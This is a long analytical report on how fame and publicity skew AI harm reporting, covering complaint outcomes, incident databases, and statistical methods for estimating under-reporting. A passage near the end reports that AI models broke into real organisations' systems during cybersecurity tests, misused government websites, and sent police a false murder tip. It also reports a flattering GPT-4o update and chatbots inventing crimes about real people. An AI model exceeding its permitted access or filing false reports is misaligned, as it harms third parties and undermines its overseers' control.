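| Blackburn, Gemma | Invented sexual offence | Possible defamation | Removing a model from one website | Hours after her letter |
| King's estate, Sora | Demeaning videos | Heirs' rights in some states | Blocking one person's likeness | About three weeks after launch |
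| Cranston, Sora | Unauthorised videos | Likeness rights in some states | Enforcing an existing policy | About three weeks after launch |
| Holmen, ChatGPT | Invented murders | European data protection law | Correcting or blocking an answer | No fix specific to him |
| GPT-4o users, 2025 | Loss of a model | None apparent | Restoring a menu option | About a day |
| GPT-4o users, 2026 | Loss of a model | None apparent | Keeping an old model | No fix |
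| Critics of Grok, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Various laws | Restricting image editing | Weeks after launch, and only partial |

Severity doesn't explain well how OpenAI responded to complaints. Few falsehoods could be worse than saying that a man killed his children, yet Holmen got a standard reply, while people who missed an old model had it back in a day. The number of people exposed is a partial defence for OpenAI. Holmen's story appeared in a private conversation, whereas many people saw the videos of King, so a company considering total harm might reasonably have dealt with the videos first. But even one person who believed the story about Holmen could have done him a lot of damage.

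Legal liability explains the audit of X better than it explains the other cases. GPT-4o's users got a quick result without any obvious legal claim. Holmen received only a template, despite having a legal right to accurate data. A copyright notice is a request for one specific action, and a platform that ignores it risks liability, whereas a person with a claim under data protection law may have to wait for a regulator to decide what the company must do. A legal right may therefore help an unknown complainant mainly when it comes with a simple procedure and a deadline.

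Ease of repair fits more of the cases. Google and OpenAI could restrict or restore a product quickly, but neither could easily remove a falsehood from a model. Ease of repair can't fully explain Holmen's treatment, though, because OpenAI had told noyb it could block information on certain prompts, and by late 2024 it was blocking other people's names. In the audit, deleting a picture was equally easy whichever form the complainant used.

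Press coverage is the hardest explanation to separate from fame. Blackburn's letter was public, Sora's videos had spread widely and Bloomberg's report came two days before X first restricted Grok. But a case without coverage would be unlikely to appear in this list. Coverage also doesn't guarantee a change, since the second GPT-4o protest made the news and failed. The BBC reported Holmen's case in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* only after ChatGPT had stopped telling the story, so the case doesn't show what earlier coverage might have achieved.

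Fame probably helps most by giving people more ways to complain. Blackburn could question Google at a hearing, and Cranston had a union and agents whom OpenAI wanted to work with. Researchers posing as an unknown 13-year-old sent 20 reports through OpenAI's web form and got one reply. These cases are too few and too different to measure the advantage, but they suggest that influential people often bypass the ordinary complaints process. If so, a company that examined only its flags for popularity skew would miss some of the most influential complaints it receives.

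### Who else benefited?

A prominent person's complaint can help people who never complained. Cranston's complaint seems to have helped others the most, because OpenAI said it had strengthened its controls for anyone who hadn't opted in. An unknown actor should in principle benefit as much as Cranston does, but a control that works by recognising names or faces may protect well-known people better. The joint statement doesn't explain how OpenAI's controls work.

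The agreement with King's estate helped fewer people. OpenAI said other estates could ask it to stop the use of a likeness, but *Forgiveness Before Permission* notes that the company continued to allow videos of dead celebrities in general. Each family therefore has to learn about the videos and make its own request. Even large organisations find this difficult. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA said rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material, according to Michigan Public (2025).

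Blackburn's complaint led Google to remove Gemma from AI Studio for everyone, which also protected other people it might have falsely accused of crimes there. Developers could still use the model by other means, though some presumably lost a convenient one. The block on "David Mayer" stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone with that name. GPT-4o's return helped only paying users.

X's restrictions on Grok were meant to protect everyone, whether or not they had complained, but X did not enforce them well enough. It could also have suspended a few users. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, nine people accounted for 20% of the confirmed cases, or about 34 each. Suspending those nine would have protected unknown targets as well as famous ones, at least until the suspended users opened new accounts.

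A law can protect people who would not be helped by a celebrity's complaint. Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid report. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored report counted as one violation, the 25 nudity reports that X left unanswered would now cost it up to $1.3 million. Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms as the deadline arrived, but X already had a form in 2024, so only repeating the audit would show whether reports now get images removed.

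Fame would still matter at an earlier stage. Qiwei Li, who led the audit, told Hindi that victims must still search for the images, document them, report them and start again when they reappear on another site. A celebrity can pay someone to do this, and fans may alert her to new images. Someone less well known has to do most of it herself, and the 48 hours don't begin until she finds the picture.

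## What do incident monitors see, and what do they miss?

Outsiders can't see an AI company's user flags or conversations, so researchers and governments often study harm from AI through public incident databases. These databases rely mainly on news reports, so they usually miss harms that no journalist has written about. Most of the evidence on these gaps is about AI, but the effects of publicity are illustrated by analogy with drug and vaccine safety.

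### How a news story becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database depends on submissions, mostly of news articles. Many of its first cases came from Google searches, in which a research assistant opened promising links from the first three pages of results. The database describes its contents as "public incidents", not as all known incidents.

Most contributors now submit articles they come across about incidents, though some use keyword alerts or translation tools. Editors then decide what to include. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents. Just 123 named contributors sent 84% of the submissions, about 40 each, so the database depends heavily on what a small group happens to read.

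The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day, of which 10 to 30 qualify as incidents or as hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

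Some of these entries are duplicates. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to create a separate entry. A case that stays in the news for months can therefore appear several times. If stories about famous victims stay in the news longer, which seems likely, those stories will also get more entries.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

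Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small advantages multiply from one filter to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harm to a well-known person has an 80% chance of passing each of the first five filters and a harm to an unknown person has a 40% chance. About 33% of the harms to well-known people pass all five, compared with about 1% of the harms to unknown people, so a twofold advantage at each filter becomes a 32-fold advantage overall.

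Mengesha and colleagues give two contrasting examples. A database will probably include an American chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral and prompts a statement from the company. It will probably miss a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

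*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and that their coverage may reflect harm to some groups more than others. The paper adds that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, almost all of them through reports in English. The OECD's monitor takes some account of geography by ranking news outlets within their own countries, but it applies this ranking after an incident has qualified, to choose the articles that describe it.

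Organisations can help an obscure victim get through these filters. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, was not a public figure, but the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him and the BBC reported it. Children depend on other people even more. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three public collections and found that every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit. It also warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone can report.

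### How much do the databases miss?

None of the available figures compares famous victims with obscure ones, but some count incidents by company. In an early snapshot of the AI Incident Database, Tesla had deployed the system in 39 incidents and Facebook in 36, about 6% of the total each, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). In a more recent set of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI was linked to more than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which reports that result, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. But companies with more users should also cause more incidents, and neither count adjusts for use, so the counts are hard to interpret.

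Mengesha and colleagues did estimate use for one kind of harm. They looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot for thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and counted a response as harmful if it encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They then searched both databases for matching cases.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
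| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

By these estimates, the average chatbot conversation became safer, and the total number of harmful conversations rose much less than sixfold. Someone who looked only at the AI Incident Database might conclude that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

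By these estimates, there was roughly one entry for every 1.2 million harmful conversations in 2024 and one for every 330,000 in 2025, so a harmful conversation was about 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry in 2025. But only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe individual people. The others cover safety tests or general warnings, and without them the figure falls to 1.8 times. Growing press interest could explain the increase, but with so few entries, even a 1.8-fold increase could be chance.

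The estimates of harm are rough too. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures on its own users to every chatbot. They also used the rate at which OpenAI's models gave undesirable answers in "challenging" conversations about self-harm, which is probably higher than the rate in ordinary ones. Most of the harmful conversations presumably didn't lead to an injury, whereas both of the database's entries for 2024 concern suicides. The databases may therefore capture deaths much better than bad answers, though the figures don't show what share of deaths they include.

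Counting entries can also mislead because the events they describe differ so much in scale. One entry may describe a single death and another a problem affecting tens of thousands of people. Nor is every entry a separate case. In the OECD's monitor, 77 entries matched the search for 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories left only three individual cases.

### What publicity does to reports

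Drug safety specialists have long dealt with the effects of publicity on reports. They call it notoriety bias when people report a side effect more often because it is well known, and stimulated reporting when a warning or news coverage causes a surge in reports.

If two vaccines each cause the same side effect in 1,000 people, and doctors normally report 2% of cases, each vaccine will have 20 reports. If news coverage of one vaccine raises its reporting rate to 20%, that vaccine will have 200 reports and look ten times as dangerous as the other, although the risk is the same.

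Publicity can also draw attention to a real danger. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports of possible side effects, and its staff look for those that occur unusually often after a particular vaccine. Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors published cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. According to Dai and colleagues, later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the higher risk was limited to younger men. The published cases may have encouraged doctors to report more myocarditis, but early discussion was about a general risk, so publicity alone doesn't easily explain why the reports pointed to a higher risk in one group.

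Similarly, after widely reported lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots, journalists and grieving families may be more likely to check whether someone who died by suicide had been talking to one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, calls the general problem "attention bias". Contributors submit more incidents when AI is in the news, and each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper describes under-reporting as probably by far the larger effect, but it doesn't measure either.

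Journalists also lose interest in some subjects and take up others. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted reports into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. The share of coverage rose for some themes, fell for others, and fluctuated for the rest. A falling share could mean that a harm has become rarer, that other harms have grown, or that journalists no longer find it newsworthy.

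### Collecting experiences instead of news

Dai and colleagues propose a system that would not depend on journalists. They call it aggregated individual reporting, and it has three components:

1. **Individual reporting.** People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
2. **Aggregation for evaluation.** An organisation combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
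3. **Action that depends on the evaluation.** When the reports show a certain pattern, the organisation takes action.

A hospital might invite staff to report mistakes by an AI system that writes up appointments. One report of a wrong dose could be a fluke, but if many reports concern medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and ask the developer to fix the problem.

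The argument for collecting and combining individual reports is that users notice problems developers didn't think to test for, but a single bad experience is easy to dismiss. Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a response. Dai and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement action prompted by patterns in those complaints, even though academics have found worrying patterns.

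Collecting data directly from users can also reveal harm to people whom English-language news tends to overlook. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

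The same case shows that nobody can make a company act on the results, which is a weakness of the proposal. A company that runs its own system can fix problems quickly, but it can also ignore or hide what it learns. An outside organisation can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues also worry about false reports from people trying to manipulate the results, and about people who don't report because it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. As of June 2026, they knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

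The proposal wouldn't remove popularity skew either. It would reduce the influence of journalists, but well-organised groups could still report more readily than others. How an organisation publicises the system would also matter, since a social media advertisement and an invitation after each appointment will reach different people. Dai and colleagues treat differences in reporting rates as a research problem, and one method they describe assumes a limit on how much the rates can vary.

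### Flattery on Twitter, delusions on Reddit

Dai and colleagues use two problems with ChatGPT to argue that the public's informal reports work better for some problems than for others. One is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, whose effects were widespread and easy to share. Dai and colleagues conjecture that likes, retweets and Twitter's ranking of posts crudely combined these reports by showing that many people had the same problem and agreed that it was bad.

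Around the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. *Rolling Stone* and *The New York Times* covered the subject, but OpenAI took no equally quick and public action. Dai and colleagues say the obvious reason is that the delusions were a more complicated problem than the flattery, which OpenAI could deal with by restoring an earlier model. They speculate that the format also mattered, because Reddit threads and magazine features tell individual stories, which are less convincing as evidence of a general fault.

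These explanations are hard to separate with only two cases. The delusions received national coverage, so a lack of publicity can't be the whole reason for the slower response. If OpenAI had been able to fix both problems easily, the comparison would be better evidence of how the way people complained affected the response.

OpenAI later published data on a related danger, reporting in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the 850 million weekly users ChatGPT had by December, that would be about 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI also reported that newer models gave fewer undesirable answers in such conversations. By Mengesha and colleagues' reading of its data, the share of undesirable answers fell from about 60% for the default model in early 2025 to 8% by the end of the year. These figures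 require access to the conversations, so they could not have come from news stories or Reddit posts.

Researchers can learn from public posts without waiting for one to go viral. Dai and colleagues cite their analysis of ChatGPT's main Reddit forum, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support seemed to increase substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. A monitor could have noticed this almost as it happened. But researchers can't tell from the posts how common such use was among people who don't write on Reddit.

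### Looking at conversations directly

Instead of relying on complaints, a company can examine a sample of real conversations. Anthropic's system Clio takes a batch of chats, groups similar ones using k-means clustering, a standard statistical method, and has Claude write a label for each group. It is meant to reveal uses of Claude that nobody thought to look for. A chat about a film star counts the same as one about a shopkeeper.

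Sampling also lets researchers estimate how common a harm is, as *Who's in Charge?* did for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs. But samples can miss very rare harms. If a harm occurs once in a million conversations, a random sample of a million has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

Clio would also have trouble with false claims about obscure people. It groups chats by topic, so a chat containing an invented fraud conviction for a tenant would probably end up among accurate chats about tenants. A report from the tenant would be more useful, if the tenant ever saw the answer. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that reports and samples reveal different things, because a person who reports a chat has already judged something in it to be wrong.

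Companies can also search their records for a particular problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

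Anthropic's first search missed a set of tests, which the company found in August while gathering records for the independent evaluator METR. These tests contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that this scan picked out and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

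Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October, saying its models had misused real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It found them in a review of its models' activity that it began in July, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site.

In one of these cases, a harm went unnoticed even though the evidence was in the victim's own files. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved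 Philly murder* (2026).

Anthropic found the tip through its July search, not because the victim was famous or the police complained. Publicity still played a part, because the search followed OpenAI's disclosure. Such searches also depend on what a company chooses to look for and reveal. A scan for web addresses can find a model that has reached the internet, but it won't find a false accusation in a chat. These records came from the company's own tests and internal use, so they provide little evidence about harm to people in customers' conversations.

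### What companies must report by law

Legal reporting duties could reveal obscure harms, because a company must report a qualifying incident whether or not the victim is well known. The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but companies that only deploy these models do not have to.

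Many reports of the first kind will probably not appear for some time. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The Act also provides for public feedback, but Dai and colleagues consider its provisions too general to show how a working system should collect and use that feedback.

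California's SB 53 imposes a narrower duty. It applies to a few companies that develop the most advanced models, and it covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. A chatbot that falsely accuses one person of a crime, or slowly makes thousands of people dependent on it, would fall far below these thresholds. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, but Mengesha and colleagues say it still leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

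The public may learn little even from the incidents companies report. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in the California or New York law to disclose the reports publicly. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and none has a mandate to combine or publish them. Unless that changes, researchers won't be able to use the reports to check whose harms the news has missed.

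## Can the skew be measured when the true number of harms is unknown?

A company that receives 1,000 flags about film stars and ten about shopkeepers can't tell from those numbers who suffered more harm. If users flag 10% of harms to film stars and 0.1% of harms to shopkeepers, each group suffered 10,000 harms. If users flag 10% of harms to both, film stars suffered 100 times as many. Both explanations fit the flags, and more flags of the same kind wouldn't rule out either.

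To choose between them, researchers need something besides the number of flags, such as repeat reports about one incident, an assumption about how people report, or a check that doesn't rely on flags. They have tried these methods mostly on city services, vaccines, mortgages and social media, so most of the evidence applies to AI by analogy. The work on ratings used real AI answers but simulated users.

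### Why the gaps matter

Statisticians classify missing data by the reason for the gaps. If a computer fault deleted a random tenth of a company's ratings, they would be "missing completely at random" and the rest would still be representative. Data are "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst can see. For example, if people are more likely to rate answers on phones than on laptops, and nothing else affects who rates, the company can average the ratings for each device and weight each average by that device's share of all conversations. Flags and ratings are usually "missing not at random", meaning the chance of a gap also depends on things the analyst can't see, so this kind of reweighting can't fully correct them.

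Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, compared the ratings that users of an online radio service gave to randomly chosen songs with those they gave to songs they had picked themselves. The two sets of ratings looked very different. Many users also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The team could see the difference only because it had collected ratings of random songs.

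A large sample doesn't help if it is unrepresentative. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two surveys of Covid-19 vaccination, one with about 250,000 responses a week and the other with about 75,000. Both overestimated vaccination compared with official records. In India, a survey with about 25,000 responses a week was typically as inaccurate as a random sample of two people, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

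The operators of one of the American surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that such a measure doesn't help to judge how well a survey tracks trends. The same defence works for flags if people's willingness to report stays constant. A rise from 100 flags to 200 then means that harm has doubled, even if nobody knows the total. News coverage or a campaign can easily change that willingness.

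### Learning from repeat reports

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to estimate reporting rates from reports alone. They studied the systems through which residents tell a city about problems such as fallen trees. The first report shows that a problem exists. The researchers then count further reports about it until the city inspects or repairs it, or until a fixed period ends, and combine the results for similar problems:

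reporting rate = repeat reports / total observation time

The first report doesn't count towards the rate, because a problem with no reports wouldn't be in the data. The end of the observation period also has to be chosen carefully, because if the researchers stopped observing just before each second report, they would always count zero repeats.

In an invented example, two districts have 50 reported potholes each, and each pothole is observed for ten days after its first report, giving 500 pothole-days per district. Residents of the first district send 100 repeat reports, or 0.2 per pothole per day, so the first report of a new pothole takes five days on average to arrive. Residents of the second send 25, or 0.05 per pothole per day, so the first report takes 20 days on average.

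The same rates can be used to estimate how many potholes nobody reported, although Liu and colleagues concentrate on delays. Suppose routine roadworks fill any pothole that goes unreported for ten days. The chance that a pothole is never reported is then e^(−0.2 × 10), or 14%, in the first district and e^(−0.05 × 10), or 61%, in the second. The 50 known potholes in each district therefore imply totals of about 58 in the first and 127 in the second.

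The New York data consisted of 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The team removed requests that the city never inspected and any repeat calls it could identify as coming from the same person, which left 81,638 incidents. People reported problems three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, even when the type of problem and the inspector's assessment of risk were the same. Between Manhattan as a whole and Queens, the estimated delays differed by a factor of about two.

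| Problem with an average-sized tree | Average delay in Manhattan | Average delay in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots, sewers or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Reporting was faster in areas with higher population density, higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. A simple count would have hidden this, because areas with high reporting rates had, if anything, slightly fewer known incidents per tree. The study also covered 949,352 requests to Chicago's transport and water departments. The results there were broadly similar, with large differences between areas, though some demographic patterns differed.

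Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, provided a good test. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Since the researchers knew roughly when the damage had happened, they could compare real delays with their predictions. The correlation between the two was 0.88 when they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore much better at comparing neighbourhoods or types of problem than at predicting the delay for a single tree.

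It also depends on a minority of incidents. The team's preferred model treats about two-thirds of all incidents as unable to receive a repeat report, perhaps because they were personal requests or because officials had already marked the tree.

### Why private chats and campaigns defeat the method

An ordinary chatbot conversation has one viewer, so nobody else can send the repeat report that the method relies on. Liu and colleagues warn similarly about private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. If a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for a tenant and the landlord who asked flags it, there will be no repeat reports, whether such landlords flag 1% of these errors or 90%.

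A company could count a false claim as one incident even when several users receive it separately. That might work for a singer thousands of people ask about, but not for a tenant one landlord asks about once. Public feeds of AI-generated videos suit the method better, because many people can see and report the same video.

The reports must also be independent of one another, which they aren't in a campaign. Suppose a campaign sends 300 extra reports about one pothole in the first district. The estimated rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 per day, and the estimated chance that a pothole goes unreported falls from 14% to 0.03%. The district now seems to have almost no unreported potholes, although residents are no quicker to report the other 49. Removing repeat calls by the same person wouldn't solve this, because a campaign recruits many people.

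Even honest, independent reports can be misleading if some harms in a group are much more visible than others. The visible harms are more likely to get a first report and attract most of the repeat reports, so the estimated reporting rate will be too high for the harms that nobody has reported. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing incidents of similar type and risk. This would be harder for AI-generated videos, since a company can't easily predict which of two similar videos will go viral.

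### How much over-reporting would explain the pattern?

A company that can't estimate reporting rates can still ask how unequal they would have to be to explain the reports it receives. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turned this question into a statistical test. Some of the same researchers later proposed aggregated individual reporting for AI systems. Their test rests on a simple identity:

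over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting ratio

A group's over-representation is its share of reports divided by its share of users. Its relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate, and its relative reporting ratio is its number of reports per harm divided by the average number. Over-representation equals relative risk multiplied by the relative reporting ratio because reports per person equal harms per person multiplied by reports per harm, both for the group and for all users.

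Let β be a group's over-representation and b the highest relative reporting ratio that seems plausible. The group's relative risk is then at least β/b. For example, if a group sends 1.75 times its expected share of reports and no group's reporting ratio is more than 1.25 times the average, its members are harmed at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average person.

The conclusion can be wrong if b is set too low. In the earlier example of Groups A and B, the famous group had about ten times the average number of flags per harm, so a company that set b at 1.25 would have mistaken skew for danger. The ratio also includes false reports, so a mass-reporting campaign can push it far above a limit that seemed safe.

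The test can also miss a badly harmed group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and suffers harm at twice the average rate, but sends a quarter as many reports per harm as average. It suffers 20% of the harms but sends 5% of the reports, which is half its share of users. Its over-representation is therefore 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, and a test that looks for over-represented groups will never flag it.

A company needs a lower limit on such a group's reporting ratio before it can conclude that the group is safe. If the ratio could be as low as a quarter, a group that files half its expected share of reports could still face twice the average risk. A company that ignores a group because its members rarely complain has assumed such a limit, perhaps without noticing.

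### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Reports arrive one at a time, and a company that checks its data after each one has many chances to raise a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore designed tests that keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group at or below 10%, however often the company looks. One test works like a series of bets. For each group, the company starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the group's share of reports is above a chosen limit. If the group keeps appearing too often, the winnings grow. With 29 groups, the company flags a group once its dollar has grown to $290. For a group below the limit, the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most 1 in 290, so the chance of wrongly flagging any of the 29 groups is at most 10%.

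The team replayed real reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination in the order in which the US reporting system received them. With the limit set at twice a group's expected share, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With the limit at three times the expected share, it flagged the men after 80 reports and the boys after 302.

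Later research confirmed that young men were at higher risk, so the test found the right groups, and it needed few reports. But the researchers already knew that myocarditis was worth examining. They also had good figures on who had been vaccinated, though they had to estimate the number in each combination of age and sex from separate totals.

Mortgages were a harder test. The team used data on about 183,000 people who had applied to three large US lenders in 2019, and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. No reporting system existed, so the team simulated reports from refused applicants under three assumptions about who would complain. These are the betting test's average results over 100 runs:

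| Who reports most | Highest relative reporting ratio | Reports before first alarm, limit 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, limit 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

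(In one run in the top row, the test had not raised an alarm at the higher limit after 40,000 reports.)

The groups that the betting test flagged had, on average, suffered far more unfair refusals than other groups, even when most complaints came from people with poor finances. When complaints were less relevant, the test flagged groups sooner, but those groups had been less severely harmed. A quicker test that is strictly valid only for large samples was less reliable. With the limit at 1.6 and most complaints coming from people with poor finances, the first group that the quicker test flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

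In the simulation, an applicant's finances alone determined the chance of a report. No group was better organised than another with the same finances, so the results don't show how well the test works on the kind of reporting that produces popularity skew.

Applying the test to chatbots raises another problem, because it requires knowing each group's share of the population. A company may know roughly who its users are, but the target of a harmful answer may never have used the chatbot. To test for harm to private individuals, the company would have to know what share of its chatbot's answers concern them. It could estimate that share by reading a random sample of conversations, but it could then also look for the harms directly in the same sample.

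### Filling in the missing ratings

Ratings pose a similar problem, and a simulation by Morandi and Viswanathan shows how much a statistical correction can help. They took 20,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had scored and counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. They then sorted the answers into 18 topics and discarded about half because they fitted none. In the simulation, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate.

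| Method | Estimated share of satisfactory answers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% | – |
| Raw average of ratings | 26.2% | 36.3 points |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 37.9% | 24.6 points |
| Model with assumed response rates | 54.8% | 7.7 points |

Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to ratings from topics where users rate a smaller share of answers. If users rate 2% of answers about coding and 10% of answers about recipes, each coding rating counts five times as much as a recipe rating. This corrects for differences in rating rates between topics, but not for dissatisfied users rating more often than satisfied ones within the same topic.

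Researchers can't tell from ratings alone how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to rate an answer, so Morandi and Viswanathan assume that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with a wide margin around both figures. Even with these assumptions, the 95% range for the share of satisfactory answers runs from 37.6% to 72.0%.

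These assumptions closely matched the simulation. Response rates drawn evenly from between 2% and 12% average 7%, and the typical ratio between dissatisfied and satisfied users was about 3. The result therefore shows that the model works when its assumptions are roughly right. When the simulated users were equally likely to rate whether or not they were satisfied, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points for the raw average to 12.5 for the model.

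A real company wouldn't know which case it was in. Suppose 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, as in an example in the paper. The odds that an answer satisfied its user are then half the ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to satisfied users' response rate. Morandi and Viswanathan consider ratios from 1.5 to 6 typical, which puts the share of satisfied users between 43% and 75%. Those ratios may not apply to every chatbot, since on some of them satisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating than dissatisfied ones.

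A random sample of n answers has a typical squared error of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share. By that measure, the raw average of the roughly 1,700 simulated ratings was no more accurate than a random sample of two answers. The corrected estimate was about as accurate as a random sample of 40, so a company that wanted only this average could have asked someone to read 40 randomly chosen answers instead.

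The correction also doesn't show who is harmed. It estimates users' average satisfaction, so it can't detect an answer that pleases the user but defames someone else. The model's groups are topics, not people, and an average of 62.5% could hide a much lower figure for answers about a particular community. Morandi and Viswanathan also assume that feedback is honest and leave coordinated campaigns to future work.

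### Checking a sample at random

A random audit avoids most of these assumptions. The company selects outputs at random, whether or not anyone flagged them, and reviewers judge them without seeing any flags. From the results, the company can estimate how many harms each group suffered. Dividing a group's flags by its estimated harms gives its flags per harm, and comparing its share of flags with its share of estimated harms shows the skew.

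In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million reports from New York residents about 139 types of problem with about a million city inspections covering five of those types. They kept only inspections that didn't appear to be responses to reports. For rats, they looked for weeks in which inspectors had visited many buildings in the same area, which suggested the visits were scheduled.

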